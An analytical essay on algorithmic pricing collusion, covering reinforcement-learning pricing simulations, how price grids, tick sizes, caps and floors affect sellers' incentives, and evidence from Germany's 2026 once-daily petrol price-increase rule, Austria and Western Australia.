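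*Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains the literature's distinction between genuine collusion, in which rewards and punishments sustain high prices, and spurious collusion, in which the algorithms have merely failed to find profitable undercutting. The economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found early support for the spurious reading by changing how the programs learn. When short-sighted programs also used calculated profits to update their estimates for prices they had not charged, prices fell to the competitive level. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that this result depends on how the algorithms explore, and that programs which explore at random do learn genuine collusion. The new audit also uses random exploration, so that reply does not rebut its findings. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call the collusion they found genuine when tested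 against a one-period price cut but spurious when tested against the best plan, which seems about right.

### High prices from shared errors

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) gives a possible explanation for high prices that does not rely on punishment. It shows how two programs with no memory can keep cooperating by mistake.

In their game, two players have $2 each and decide whether to put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor of g, between 1 and 2, and they split it equally. If g is 1.8, each gets $3.60 when both pay in and $2 when neither does. If only one pays in, that player ends up with $1.80 and the other with $3.80. Each player therefore earns more by keeping the money, whatever the other does, just as a seller in a single round earns more by undercutting.

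Each program has two estimates, one for paying in and one for keeping the money. While both pay in, each occasionally tries keeping the money and earns more, so its estimate for keeping rises until one program switches. The other soon follows, because paying in alone earns less than keeping the money. Both programs then get only $2 a round, and because they keep the money in almost every round, their estimates for keeping it fall quickly. They rarely try paying in, so their estimates for that hardly move and still reflect the time when the other player was paying in too. Paying in soon has the higher estimate, and both programs go back to it at almost the same time.

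Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. For programs that start with identical estimates, they prove in a continuous-time approximation that cooperation can last only if the exploration rate ε is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g).

At g = 1.8, the programs would have to choose at random in two thirds of rounds before competition became certain. At g = 1.2, where there is less to gain from cooperating, 18% of rounds is enough. The mistake also disappears if a program updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed, because then no estimate can stay out of date longer than the others.

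Coupling alone can't explain the high prices in the pricing simulations, because programs without memory came close to competitive prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso offer the interpretation that similar correlated errors arise during training and the high price remains once exploration stops. Their tests cover only one discount factor and one length of memory, so they do not rule out a larger role for punishment in other settings.

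### A different algorithm

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) replaces the table with neural networks. The algorithm, soft actor-critic, trains one network to estimate how profitable each price is and another to choose prices. Learning about one price also changes its estimates for nearby prices, and it can explore more in states where the best price is less clear. It can pick any price in roughly the same range as before, instead of choosing from a grid.

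The programs learned much faster, in about 50,000 periods, but they did not push prices as high. Profit gains averaged about 30% over 100 runs and ranged from 10% to 60%, while sellers choosing prices at random would have reached about 40%. Frick then forced each program to make the usual one-period price cut. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of these tests, and when it was profitable, the gain was usually a few hundredths of a percent or less.

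The 36% alone is not very strong evidence of punishment, because the cut already failed to raise profit in 41% of tests after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still near the competitive level. The way responses vary with the size of the deviation is more persuasive. In a run that Frick maps in detail, prices return to their high level after a small deviation but settle near the competitive price after a large one. Two programs whose prices always return to the same level could not produce this pattern. Of the one-period cuts that failed to raise profit, 83% also failed when the program repeated them for five periods.

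Frick did not calculate the best complete plan against each rival, so it is unknown whether these programs would pass the test that the Q-learning pairs failed. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2024) also reports punishment by neural-network programs, in a simulated market for goods with a sell-by date, such as airline seats. The programs colluded even though theory rules out collusion in that market. A threat is worthless on the last day, so collusion should fail then, and therefore on each earlier day as well.

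Even the Q-learning programs in the audit had room for punishing strategies, though they did not learn them. Punishing strategies built by hand fit in a table of the same size. It would be a mistake to conclude that pricing algorithms in general cannot learn to punish, and the audit does not claim this.

### German petrol stations

There is less evidence from real markets. The best-known study is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu, who followed German petrol stations as pricing software spread among them. The stations did not announce when they adopted the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred adoption from abrupt changes in a station's pricing, such as how often it changed its prices. They could then compare stations that adopted alone with stations whose nearby rivals also adopted.

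Frick reports that average margins rose by almost a third when nearby rivals also adopted the pricing software. Friedrich and colleagues put the increase at 38%. A station that adopted it alone saw no significant change. The margin is a small part of the pump price, so drivers paid far less than a third more. The pattern is still troubling, because software that was merely better at predicting demand should have helped a station whatever its neighbours did.

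Assad and colleagues observed prices but not the software behind them, so their study cannot settle whether punishment or coupled errors expl, as both would fit the pattern. It is also unclear whether the stations' programs learned the way the simulated ones do. Margins took about two years to rise. Frick notes that stations changed prices about once an hour, which makes roughly 17,500 periods in that time, far fewer than Q-learning needs and only about a third of what soft actor-critic needs. Human petrol sellers in an earlier study took about as long to coordinate.

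It is also uncertain how many sellers use learning software. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a survey in which 27% of companies that supply repricing software described their algorithms as self-learning. In the journal version of *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer and colleagues add that the simulated firms all start the same algorithm at the same time, with the same settings and list of prices. They argue that real firms would probably need an explicit agreement to do the same.

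### What this means for restrictions

The threshold from the repeated game is the right way to judge a restriction if punishment keeps prices high, but the exact profit from deviating matters much less if prices are high because the programs never found the profitable deviation. For example, the cap of 36 units in the Cournot market slightly lowers the profit from the best deviation. Two programs that have settled on 27 units each and stopped exploring would not react to the cap, because neither had a good estimate of that profit.

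On this second account, rules that reduce experimentation deserve more attention than rules that reduce the gain from undercutting. Suppose a company turns off random price trials when its software goes live because they annoy customers. An undercut would still earn as much as before, but the program would be much less likely to discover this. Information about untried prices can therefore protect buyers, since Asker and colleagues' programs competed once they updated their estimates for every price.

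When the programs explore also matters. They need to explore to find a high price together, and again to discover that they could profit by undercutting it. Calvano and colleagues found that profit gains tended to be largest when exploration faded slowly, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found lower prices on finer grids, where the same amount of exploration has to cover more cells. Reducing exploration early may therefore prevent high prices from forming, while reducing it late protects those that have already formed.

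*Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) models firms that each choose how often their own pricing program explores by trying random prices. It finds that firms explore more than is good for them as a group, which weakens collusion without ending it. An industry standard that limited random price trials for everyone would remove this problem for the sellers. It would look like a sensible rule for orderly pricing, but it could help learning programs collude, as the output cap helped the two Cournot firms.

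## Price grids, caps and floors

Limiting sellers to a few prices can keep prices high even when the sellers know everything about the market and care only about today's profit. A seller can undercut its rival only by moving to a lower allowed price. If that price is far enough below the current one, the seller loses more from the price cut than it gains from the extra customers.

### Undercutting by a whole tick

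Take two identical sellers with no costs. Buyers go to the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal, and their total purchases are fixed at one unit. If both sellers charge p, each earns p/2. If the tick is t, a seller that undercuts by one tick serves everyone and earns p − t. This pays only if

p − t > p/2, or p > 2t.

By our calculation, a price of up to two ticks above cost is a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game with two sellers. If the tick is 1 cent, the sellers can sustain a markup of 2 cents, which hardly matters. If the tick is 25 cents, they can sustain 50 cents. A markup of one tick is also an equilibrium, so the grid makes the higher price possible but not certain. The effect shrinks with more sellers. With n sellers and a tick of t, the limit is n × t/(n − 1), so three sellers can sustain a markup of only one tick.

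Sellers can sustain these prices without any threat of punishment, whatever their discount factor. At prices above two ticks, they need some patience, but less than on a fine grid. Suppose buyers will pay up to 100 and punishment drives profit to zero. Holding the price at 100 then requires a discount factor of at least 0.5 if the tick is tiny, but only 1/3 if the tick is 25.

When the allowed prices are unevenly spaced, whether sellers can sustain a high price depends on the gap between it and the next price down. *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers* (Han, 2021) gives an example with two market makers, dealers who stand ready to buy and sell a security and earn a markup on each trade. If they can choose only a markup of 0.1 or 0.8, each earns 0.4 when both charge 0.8, and a dealer who undercuts earns only 0.1, so neither gains by doing so. If the lower option is 0.41 instead,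 undercutting earns 0.41, and both charging 0.8 is no longer an equilibrium.

Suppose a menu of 0.1 and 0.8 gains a third option, 0.41. We calculate that the highest one-shot equilibrium drops from 0.8 to 0.41, which nearly halves the most investors could pay. Adding competitors has much less effect. With only 0.1 and 0.8 on the menu, the high markup remains an equilibrium until a ninth dealer enters the market.

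Han also studied how memoryless Q-learning programs choose from such menus. When both markups are equilibria, the theory predicts that the programs will learn the higher one. When only the lower markup is an equilibrium, the programs can still get stuck at the higher one if they start out favouring it.

### Finer grids in the simulated duopoly

The grid in the standard pricing simulations is too fine for this argument to explain much. Its steps are about 0.039, while the competitive markup is 0.473. Calvano and colleagues note that sellers who rounded the competitive price up to the next step would gain only about 12% of the extra profit available from full collusion, whereas the programs in their simulations gained 85%.

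Yet the number of prices made a large difference when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso varied it while keeping the price range fixed. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs on each grid. The first two columns below give their results, and we calculated the other two.

| Prices on the grid | Mean collusion index | Cells in each program's table | Updates per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.64 | 3,375 | 593 |
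| 50 | 0.33 | 125,000 | 16 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 1,000,000 | 2 |
| 200 | 0.23 | 8,000,000 | 0.25 |

The fall under finer grids may reflect incomplete training rather than more competition between sellers. Every pair trained for two million periods, whatever the grid, and a program updates only one cell of its table per period. With 200 prices, at least three quarters of the table therefore never changed. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso predicted the fall for this reason, not because they expected undercutting to become more attractive.

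The index barely varied across pairs on the finest grids, which suggests that these programs had learned almost nothing about each other. Its standard deviation was 0.13 with 15 prices but below 0.003 with 100 or 200. If the thousand pairs had each worked out their own prices, the index would have varied more.

The other is the price itself. We calculated that a seller would charge about 1.58, an index of 0.23, if it expected its rival to pick prices at random from the same range. That is almost exactly where the programs ended up. The original simulations started each table with the profits a seller would expect against such a rival. If the replication did the same, its programs on the finest grids finished roughly where they began.

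Calvano and colleagues trained their programs for longer, letting each session run until the programs' choices were stable, and with 100 prices the average profit gain was still 70%. An index of 0.23 corresponds to a profit gain of about 37%, so their prices must have been a good deal higher. They did not increase exploration to match the larger table either, and they suggest that programs on the finer grid would need more exploration to learn equally well.

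So the grid sweep is weak evidence that a finer grid protects buyers once programs have had time to learn. A fair test of grid size would increase the training as the table grows, and neither group did that. Programs also don't need a coarse grid to reach high prices, since the ones Frick trained earned more than the competitive profit with no grid at all. *Learning to Charge More* proves a related result for Q-learning with limited experimentation. For any number of firms and any finite price grid, it derives conditions under which high prices persist once experimentation ends, and a lower bound on the probability that they emerge.

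### Which prices the menu leaves out

The usual price grid in simulations runs from 1.43 to 1.97 in a market where a unit costs 1, so it sets a price floor 43% above cost. Calvano and colleagues chose this range to cover prices from a little below the competitive price to a little above the monopoly price, not to help the sellers.

The choice of range still limits how harsh a price war can be. If both programs charge the lowest price on the grid, each earns about 0.204 per period by our calculation, or 91% of the competitive profit. A real price war could be much harsher. The range also determines which prices the programs face while they explore. Random prices from this grid average an index of exactly 0.5, so each program begins training against a rival whose price is, on average, already halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices.

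When Calvano and colleagues extended the grid downward until the lowest price was just below cost, the profit gain fell from 85% but stayed above 60%. The floor raised the sellers' profits but was not the main reason they were high.

When Epivent and Lambin moved the grid, their programs could settle on outcomes worse for the sellers than the Nash equilibrium, and then penalise departures from them. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe it, on a grid shifted below the competitive price, the programs punished price increases towards that level. A cartel would have no reason to do this. The behaviour makes more sense if programs settle somewhere inside whatever range they have and return there after any disturbance, as the audited programs did.

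A designer who chooses the price range may therefore partly determine the outcome. This also makes the simulations harder to apply to real markets, where a seller's lowest possible price is usually well below its competitive price.

### Tick size and trading algorithms

Financial exchanges set an official tick, so the size of the tick is a real policy question there. Cartea, Chang and Penalva, in *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets*, analyse market-making algorithms that each offer to sell at a markup between 0 and 2. The lower offer usually wins the trade, but not always, because messages to an exchange can arrive late. A dealer offering a against a rival offering b wins with probability

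e^(−μa) / (e^(−μa) + e^(−μb)),

where a larger μ makes it more certain that the lower offer wins. If two dealers could charge any markup, the competitive one would be 2/μ. With a tick of t, an offer is a one-shot equilibrium if it is on the grid and lies between

2t/(e^(μt) − 1) and 2t/(1 − e^(−μt)).

These bounds are always 2t apart. As μ grows, the lower bound goes to 0 and the upper bound to 2t, which is the two-tick rule for sellers whose buyers always choose the cheaper offer.

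The table shows our calculations for μ = 2.48, where the competitive markup without a grid would be about 0.8 and the monopoly markup is 2.

| Tick | Markups that are one-shot equilibria |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 and 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 and 0.9 |

With a tick of 2, the dealers charge the monopoly markup because the only alternative earns them nothing. Halving the tick to 1 makes a much better outcome possible for investors, but the monopoly markup remains an equilibrium. Halving it again to 0.5 eliminates that equilibrium, and investors have little to gain from still smaller ticks.

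Cartea and colleagues prove that in games with two dealers and two prices, most of the algorithms they study settle on a one-shot equilibrium. The equilibrium they reach depends on where they start. With a tick of 1 and a low μ of 1.39, 73% of starting points led to the monopoly markup and the rest to the lower markup. With finer ticks, the algorithms often missed the most competitive equilibrium, but this cost investors little because the equilibria were close together. Profits above the competitive level fell to about zero, from 20–30% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit.

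They call it tacit collusion when algorithms settle on any equilibrium above the lowest-priced one. This is looser than the usual meaning, because no dealer in these equilibria could gain by undercutting even once. They defend the label by noting that when one algorithm starts making low offers more often, its rival gradually learns to do the same, which works like a slow punishment. That defense seems weak when the algorithms cannot see each other's prices, but the cost to investors is the same whichever label is used.

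Q-learning again behaved differently. The programs in this version have no memory, and a finer price grid only reduced their excess profits from 30–40% to 20–30%. In one example, a program stuck at a markup of 2 earned 0.24 per round while its rival charged a markup of 1 and earned 0.88. The first program would have earned 0.5 by matching its rival, with no risk of retaliation. It stayed at the higher markup because its estimate for the lower one was out of date, a problem that a finer grid cannot fix.

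A fine grid also takes longer to learn. With a tick of 1, the better-behaved algorithms needed about two million rounds to settle, or 33 minutes at one offer per millisecond. With a tick of 0.1, they needed about 200 million, or eight and a half trading days. If the algorithms start with high offers and lower them gradually, investors overpay in the meantime. Cartea and colleagues therefore argue for a tick that is small but not as small as possible.

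Onger and Foscari (2026), in *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making*, study another group of algorithms, those with no internal regret. In the long run, such an algorithm could not have done noticeably better by replacing one of its quotes with another every time it used that quote. The program stuck at a markup of 2 fails this standard. Under a technical condition on the asset's value, Onger and Foscari prove that the average play of algorithms that meet the standard approaches competitive quotes as the tick shrinks to zero.

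### When exchanges changed their ticks

Europe had something close to an experiment in 2009, when regulators had not imposed a common tick and new trading venues could offer finer price grids than the established exchanges. The new venues immediately took business from the exchanges. *Tick Size Wars* (Foley, Meling and Ødegaard, 2023) found that trading costs fell while trading volume and the quantity of shares on offer rose. The improvements were largest for shares whose spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, had been most constrained by the old tick.

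This fits the one-tick argument, but it does not show that anyone had been colluding, because a one-tick spread cannot narrow however hard dealers compete.

Very small ticks let a trader jump ahead of someone else's offer by improving on it by a trivial amount, which makes posting a good offer less attractive. Dyhrberg, Foley and Svec (2022) conclude in *When Bigger is Better* that ticks too small to matter economically encourage this undercutting and harm the market. In *Not Too Big, Not Too Small*, Wu, Foley and Svec (2024) compare increases and cuts in tick size on a single cryptocurrency exchange and argue for an intermediate size. Larger ticks widened spreads but also increased the quantity on offer, with the strongest effects where the tick already constrained the spread.

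The case against tiny ticks depends on how exchanges queue orders. It doesn't apply to a website that sells headphones, because shoppers there have no place in a queue to protect.

### The missing odd eighths

Sellers can also limit their own choice of prices. In the early 1990s, dealers on Nasdaq, a US stock exchange, usually quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. As Han recounts, the finance researchers William Christie and Paul Schultz reported in 1994 that dealers in 70 of 100 actively traded shares avoided odd eighths, such as 1/8 and 3/8. This doubled the effective tick from 12.5 to 25 cents and kept spreads at 25 cents or more. By the two-tick rule, it also doubled the markup two dealers could maintain without threatening anyone.

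But the exchange still allowed odd eighths, so any dealer could break the convention by using one. The convention seems to have needed enforcement. Christie and Schultz later cited a newspaper report that dealers who narrowed the spread had suffered open harassment. If the exchange had forbidden odd eighths, dealers would not have needed to enforce the convention themselves.

Newspapers covered the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994, and on 27 May several dealers began to use odd eighths more often. Costs do not change overnight, so this is good evidence that the dealers had not needed the wider spread to cover their costs. Investors sued, and in December 1997 the brokerage firms agreed to pay about $900 million without admitting wrongdoing. Cartea and colleagues say the affair helped push American markets towards decimal prices.

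### Can a ceiling raise prices?

In the two-seller market with a tiny tick, a legal maximum price of 60 lowers the highest possible price from 100 to 60. It doesn't make collusion easier to sustain, because it shrinks the collusive profit and the gain from undercutting in the same proportion. The discount factor needed is 0.5 with or without the ceiling. So if a price ceiling harms buyers, it must be by giving sellers a focal point.

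Christopher Knittel and Victor Stango found evidence of this in *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion* (2003), a study of American credit cards in the 1980s. Many states capped the interest rate that card issuers could charge, often at 18%, and many issuers charged exactly the maximum. An issuer with high costs would do so even without collusion, so Knittel and Stango used a statistical model to separate issuers that the ceiling held down from those that would otherwise have charged less. They concluded that tacit collusion at the ceiling was common early in the decade and weakened as the market became national.

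The effect has been hard to reproduce in laboratory experiments. Mark Isaac and Charles Plott found no sign of it in *Price Controls and the Behavior of Auction Markets* (1981). Dirk Engelmann and Wieland Müller did not find it either in *Collusion through Price Ceilings?* (2011), even though they designed their experiment to make the effect more likely.

The experimenters set the costs themselves, so they knew what sellers would have charged without a ceiling, whereas Knittel and Stango had to estimate it. But a laboratory session lasts only an afternoon, while card issuers had years to get used to the 18% ceiling. The credit-card result is plausible but far from settled.

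A Q-learning program stores each price as a column in its table, and nothing marks the legal maximum as different from the other prices. A ceiling would therefore affect such a program mainly by removing the prices above it.

### Floors

A price floor changes the incentives more directly. Competing sellers with no costs would cut their prices to the floor and no further, so the floor raises the competitive price and makes a price war a weaker punishment. In the same two-seller market, sellers can hold the price at 100 only if their discount factor is at least 100/(200 − f), where f is the floor. This minimum is 0.5 with no floor, 0.56 with a floor of 20 and 0.67 with a floor of 50. Buyers are certain to pay at least the floor but somewhat less likely to pay the monopoly price, much as with the output caps in the Cournot market.

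Martin Dufwenberg, Uri Gneezy and colleagues tested a price floor with human sellers in *Price Floors and Competition* (2007). Sellers with a floor earned less in total than sellers without one, although standard theory predicts that a floor raises profits by ruling out the lowest prices. One reason may be that a seller who tries a high price gives up a safe profit when there is a floor, but risks very little without one, because the competitive outcome then pays almost nothing.

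By contrast, the Q-learning programs earned more with a floor near the competitive price than with a grid that reached down to cost. With a lower floor, they encounter more low prices while exploring and start with lower estimates of what a high price will earn. They do not weigh a safe profit against a gamble, as a person might.

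## Limits on when prices may change

A rule can affect competition by limiting when a seller may change its price, even if it leaves every price available. Germany has had such a rule for petrol stations since 1 April 2026. A station may raise its prices only once a day, at noon, but may cut them at any time.

The government introduced the rule after the war in Iran pushed up fuel prices from the end of February. By then stations were changing their prices more than 20 times a day, with seven or eight daily peaks, so drivers could hardly tell when to fill up. The government wanted the rule to make prices easier to follow and to reduce short spikes. The market is concentrated, with six companies making 84% of sales. Stations must also report price changes to a public database almost immediately, so they can monitor each other's prices as easily as drivers can.

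### What happened to petrol margins

Within weeks, economists at the German research institutes ZEW and DICE published the first evaluation, *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026). They used prices from about 15,000 stations between 18 March and 15 April. They defined a station's margin as its price without taxes and fees, minus a three-day average of the wholesale price in the Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Antwerp area.

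Their method, an interrupted time series, fits one straight line to the margins before the rule and another to the margins after it, and measures the jump between them. In simplified form,

margin = the station's usual level + β₁ × after + β₂ × day + β₃ × day × after + adjustments for weekdays and holidays,

where "after" is 0 before 1 April and 1 from then on. The jump is β₁, and β₃ shows whether the trend changed as well. The table gives the estimates in cents per litre. We calculated the last column from the reported standard errors.

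| Fuel | Jump, all adjustments included | Range over three versions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol | 5.7 | 5.7 to 6.4 | 3.2 to 8.3 |
| Diesel | 2.3 | 2.3 to 3.1 | −2.6 to 7.3 |

Jung and colleagues report a rise of 5 to 6 cents for petrol and no significant effect for diesel. The diesel interval includes both zero and 6 cents, so we cannot tell from the data whether diesel buyers also faced an increase. Diesel margins had swung by as much as 20 cents in the two weeks before the rule.

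The effect on petrol was largest at the start. It peaked at about 8 cents in the first week, which included Easter, and then settled just below 6. Small and independent stations raised their margins by about 6.7 cents, compared with 5.9 at chains with 400 or more stations. The increase was about 1.2 cents larger in the south than in the west. (The paper's introduction describes the effect in the east as weaker or absent, but its estimates there are slightly higher than in the west.)

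The rule did make prices easier to predict. Prices now peak once a day, at noon, instead of many times, and the cheapest time to buy is between about 7 a.m. and noon. Relative to the change in margins at midnight, margins fell by 5 cents at 7 a.m. and rose by 4 cents at noon. But even the cheap hours may not be cheaper than before. In *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation*, Denter (2026) compared petrol prices in Berlin in the two weeks before and after the rule took effect and found that the average was higher in every hour of the day, although crude oil cost about 1 cent less.

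The evaluation's main weakness is that it has no control group, because the rule took effect at every station on the same day. Its more than 420,000 petrol observations cover only four weeks, and anything else that moved petrol margins across Germany around 1 April would look like an effect of the rule. In ZEW's press release for the study, *The 12 O’Clock Fuel Regulation*, Schildknecht says that petrol prices had been slower than diesel prices to adjust to the war. If petrol prices were still catching up in April, some of the increase in margins would have happened anyway. But petrol margins had been fairly flat in the two weeks before the rule and jumped as soon as it began, whereas catching up should have been gradual.

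Nobody outside the industry knows how much fuel each station sells at each hour, so the study also can't show what drivers paid. Drivers who switched to late mornings paid less than the average posted price, and those who had to buy in the afternoon paid more.

### Pricing high because the price can only fall

Even a station that isn't colluding has a reason to charge more at noon. It can cut a price that is too high within minutes, but it can't raise one that is too low until the next noon. A station that cuts its price at 1 p.m. can't raise it for 23 hours, while one that cuts at 11 a.m. waits only an hour. We would therefore expect high prices after noon and low ones late in the morning even if stations ignored each other's profits.

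Denter's model isolates this motive by having only one station. The day has two periods, demand in each is either high or low, and the rule is that the second price may not exceed the first. Suppose fuel costs the station nothing, and drivers buy 10 − p units at price p when demand is low and 16 − p when it is high. Without the rule, the station would charge 5 when demand is low and 8 when it is high. With the rule, if demand is low in the first period and has an even chance of being high in the second, the station charges 6 in the first. It earns a little less then so that it can charge 6 instead of 5 if demand is high later.

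The rule raises the noon price but not the average price over the day. If demand picks up, the station must keep charging 6 when it would otherwise charge 8, which exactly offsets the higher noon price. Drivers gain from the rule in this example because they buy more when they want fuel most. After a quiet noon, their expected surplus over the day rises from 34.75 to 39.25.

The average price rises only when high demand is likely enough and much stronger than low demand (more than three times as strong if there are no costs). If drivers buy 40 − p units when demand is high and 10 − p when it is low, and high demand has at least an even chance, the station charges 20 at noon whatever the current demand. When demand is low, nobody will pay more than 10, so the station sells nothing until demand picks up or it cuts its price.

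Denter argues that this case can explain the higher prices seen throughout the day in Berlin. That seems doubtful, since German stations did not stop selling petrol at noon. The model explains the new daily pattern well, but not the 6-cent rise in the average price. Denter expects the motive to be stronger when the day has more than two periods, and leaves open how competition would affect it.

Siemroth (2026), in *The Optimal Reset-Hour of a Once-Daily Petrol Price Increase Limit*, does include competition, between two stations at opposite ends of a road. Some drivers compare prices and others buy from the nearest station. If a share λ of drivers compares prices in a given hour, both stations charge c + τ/λ, where c is the cost of fuel and τ reflects how much drivers dislike travelling. Prices are therefore highest around 7 a.m., when commuters have little choice, and lowest around 7 p.m.

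A station that may raise its price only once a day has to charge the same price across some hours. It would like to charge little in the evening and a lot the next morning, but it cannot raise the price overnight. Siemroth tested all 24 possible hours for the increase using prices from February 2026 and found that 11 a.m. was best for drivers. Stations would then charge the same price all day, and the average would fall from 180.87 to 180.67 cents a litre. Noon is not among the five best hours, but the differences are tiny.

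In this model, averaging the hours together always favours drivers, so no reset hour could raise the average price. Measured margins instead rose by about 30 times the largest predicted saving. Siemroth wrote before the rule took effect and assumed that costs were constant and that stations knew the day's demand in advance. Neither assumption fit April 2026 well. A station that feared a jump in wholesale prices before the next noon had good reason to add a cushion to its price. If these cushions caused the increase, margins should shrink as fuel markets calm down.

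An earlier paper, Martin Obradovits's *Austrian-Style Gasoline Price Regulation* (2014), models two stations over two periods, with drivers who have to search for prices. In the model, limiting stations to one price increase a day can leave drivers worse off. One problem with any such rule is that drivers who expect prices to fall have a reason to wait, which is inconvenient even when it saves them money.

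### Did the stations collude?

The rule replaced a pattern in German petrol prices that economists call Edgeworth cycles, in which stations undercut each other in small steps until margins are thin, and then one raises its price sharply and the others follow. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole explained these cycles in *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (1988). At the bottom of a cycle, every seller wants the price to go up, but each would prefer a rival to go first, because the first to move loses customers until the others follow. Buyers pay low prices while the sellers wait.

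The noon rule lets stations all raise their prices at the same time. A station that ends up more expensive than its neighbours can lower its price immediately, so no station has to risk going first. This could keep prices higher without any station threatening another, although it might also make a tacit agreement easier to keep.

The timing of the increase fits poorly with learned collusion. Margins jumped on the first day and then drifted down, whereas the rise that Assad and colleagues linked to pricing software at German stations took about two years. The April pattern looks more like a mechanical response to the rule. But large fuel companies have watched one another for decades, so we can't rule out that they adapted to the new schedule immediately.

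The larger increases at small stations don't settle the question either. Justus Haucap, a co-author, suggests in the ZEW release that the big chains held back because they are more likely to attract competition authorities' attention. His explanation is plausible but untested, and the chains did not hold back much, since their margins also rose by almost 6 cents.

The independent stations do not behave like members of a successful cartel. Just over two thirds of those that answered a survey by their trade association wanted the rule scrapped, according to dpa-AFX's *Freie Tankstellen fordern Ende der 12-Uhr-Regel* (2026). Even if the estimates are right and the margin on each litre is higher, these stations may be selling fewer litres and losing money under the rule.

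Comparing isolated stations with those that have close neighbours would be more informative, but the evaluation did not do this. An isolated station has nobody to collude with, but it still risks being stuck with a low price until the next noon. If isolated stations raised their margins by as much as the others, collusion would not be needed to explain the increase. So far, there is fairly good evidence that the rule raised petrol margins in its first two weeks, but only weak evidence that it did so through collusion.

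### The same rule in Austria

Austria has limited price increases to once a day since 2011, also with a reset at noon. Most of the evidence there is more favourable. Becker, Pfeifer and Schweikert, in *Price Effects of the Austrian Fuel Price Fixing Act* (2021), compared Austrian prices with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble Austria before the rule. Siemroth describes the result as a substantial short-run fall in prices, and Denter says it was clearest for petrol. But Jung and colleagues cite the same study as evidence of no clear effect on average prices. The descriptions might differ because prices fell early on but the fall did not last.

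Dewenter, Heimeshoff and Lüth also concluded in *Less Pain at the Pump?* (2017) that the Austrian rules had lowered prices. Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter (2025) suggested that increased market transparency may have partly undone the initial reduction over time.

In *The Effects of Gasoline Price Regulations* (2012), Haucap and Hans Christian Müller report a laboratory experiment with the opposite result. People played the part of competing stations, and the Austrian rule tended to raise both prices and profits. The experiment had a control group, which the German data lack, but it did not reproduce the habits of real drivers.

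Austria also publishes the prices of only the cheaper half of stations, whereas Germany publishes every price. An Austrian station that charges too much disappears from the list that drivers consult, which gives stations a reason to compete after the noon increase. The same rule on price changes could therefore lower prices in Austria and raise them in Germany.

### The rule from July to December 2026

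Later reports from the German authorities confirm that prices became steadier but give little evidence that they fell. In July, the Federal Cartel Office's *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026) reported clearly fewer price swings under the noon rule and found that stations had passed on most of a cut in fuel tax. The federal government's first review, as reported in Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*, counted six or seven price changes a day and concluded that fuel had probably not become cheaper.

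In the state of Saxony-Anhalt, 151 of 450 stations broke the rule in April alone, and the authorities had recorded about 10,000 breaches by mid-July, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen in Sachsen-Anhalt massenhaft verletzt* (2026). Jung and colleagues therefore evaluated a rule that stations did not fully follow.

By September the rule had few supporters. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP* (2026) reported that the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, had put it on the agenda for 25 September at Schleswig-Holstein's request. Two days before that session, *Maßnahmen zur Entlastung weiterentwickeln*, by the motorists' association ADAC, called for the rule to be abolished. ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) reported that drivers now knew when to fill up but had so far not seen the lower prices they had hoped for.

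The rule was still in force at the start of December, when the federal cabinet approved a price cap to go with it. Under the plan described in *Kabinettsbeschluss* (Bukold, 2026), the authorities will calculate a national maximum price each working day by adding a fixed margin (15.3 cents a litre for standard petrol) and value added tax to wholesale prices. Each maximum applies from noon the following day. The cap still needs approval from the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, and should run from 6 January 2027 until the end of March.

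Bukold expects the cap to limit the noon increase on many days and stations to respond by lowering their prices more slowly afterwards. The cap may also help stations coordinate their prices. Knittel and Stango concluded from credit card rates that ceilings can serve as focal points. If so, this one will be unusually easy to coordinate on, because every station will know the maximum in advance and can move to it at noon, the only time it may raise its price.

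### A price fixed for 24 hours

Western Australia went further in 2001 with a scheme called FuelWatch. Stations have to tell the government their prices a day ahead. The new prices all take effect at 6 a.m., and no station may change its price for the next 24 hours. Drivers can look up the next day's prices each afternoon.

In most theories, quick responses to undercutting sustain collusion, and the rule forbids them. A station that undercuts its neighbours keeps the extra customers for a full day, which might encourage competition. Academics and Australia's competition authority have long disputed the rule's effect on prices. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) describes the academic consensus as pointing to higher prices and tacit collusion.

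*Learning to Coordinate* (2019), by David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos, gives the most detailed account, based on 15 years of station prices in Perth. For much of that time, prices rose and fell in irregular cycles. Over about three years, the largest companies then led the other stations into a new pattern. BP, the leading retailer, experimented with raising its prices on a fixed day of the week. Rivals could see the experiments in the published data and gradually joined in. Eventually, stations raised their prices together every Thursday and lowered them by 2 cents a litre on the days in between, and their margins grew.

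FuelWatch made it easier for a company to teach its rivals the pricing pattern, but it did not cause the change on its own, since stations had been under the rule for years before the change. All stations changed prices at the same time and saw exactly what the others had done, and a company could repeat the same experiment each week until its rivals understood it. The daily cut of 2 cents acted like a self-imposed price grid, which made any larger cut stand out.

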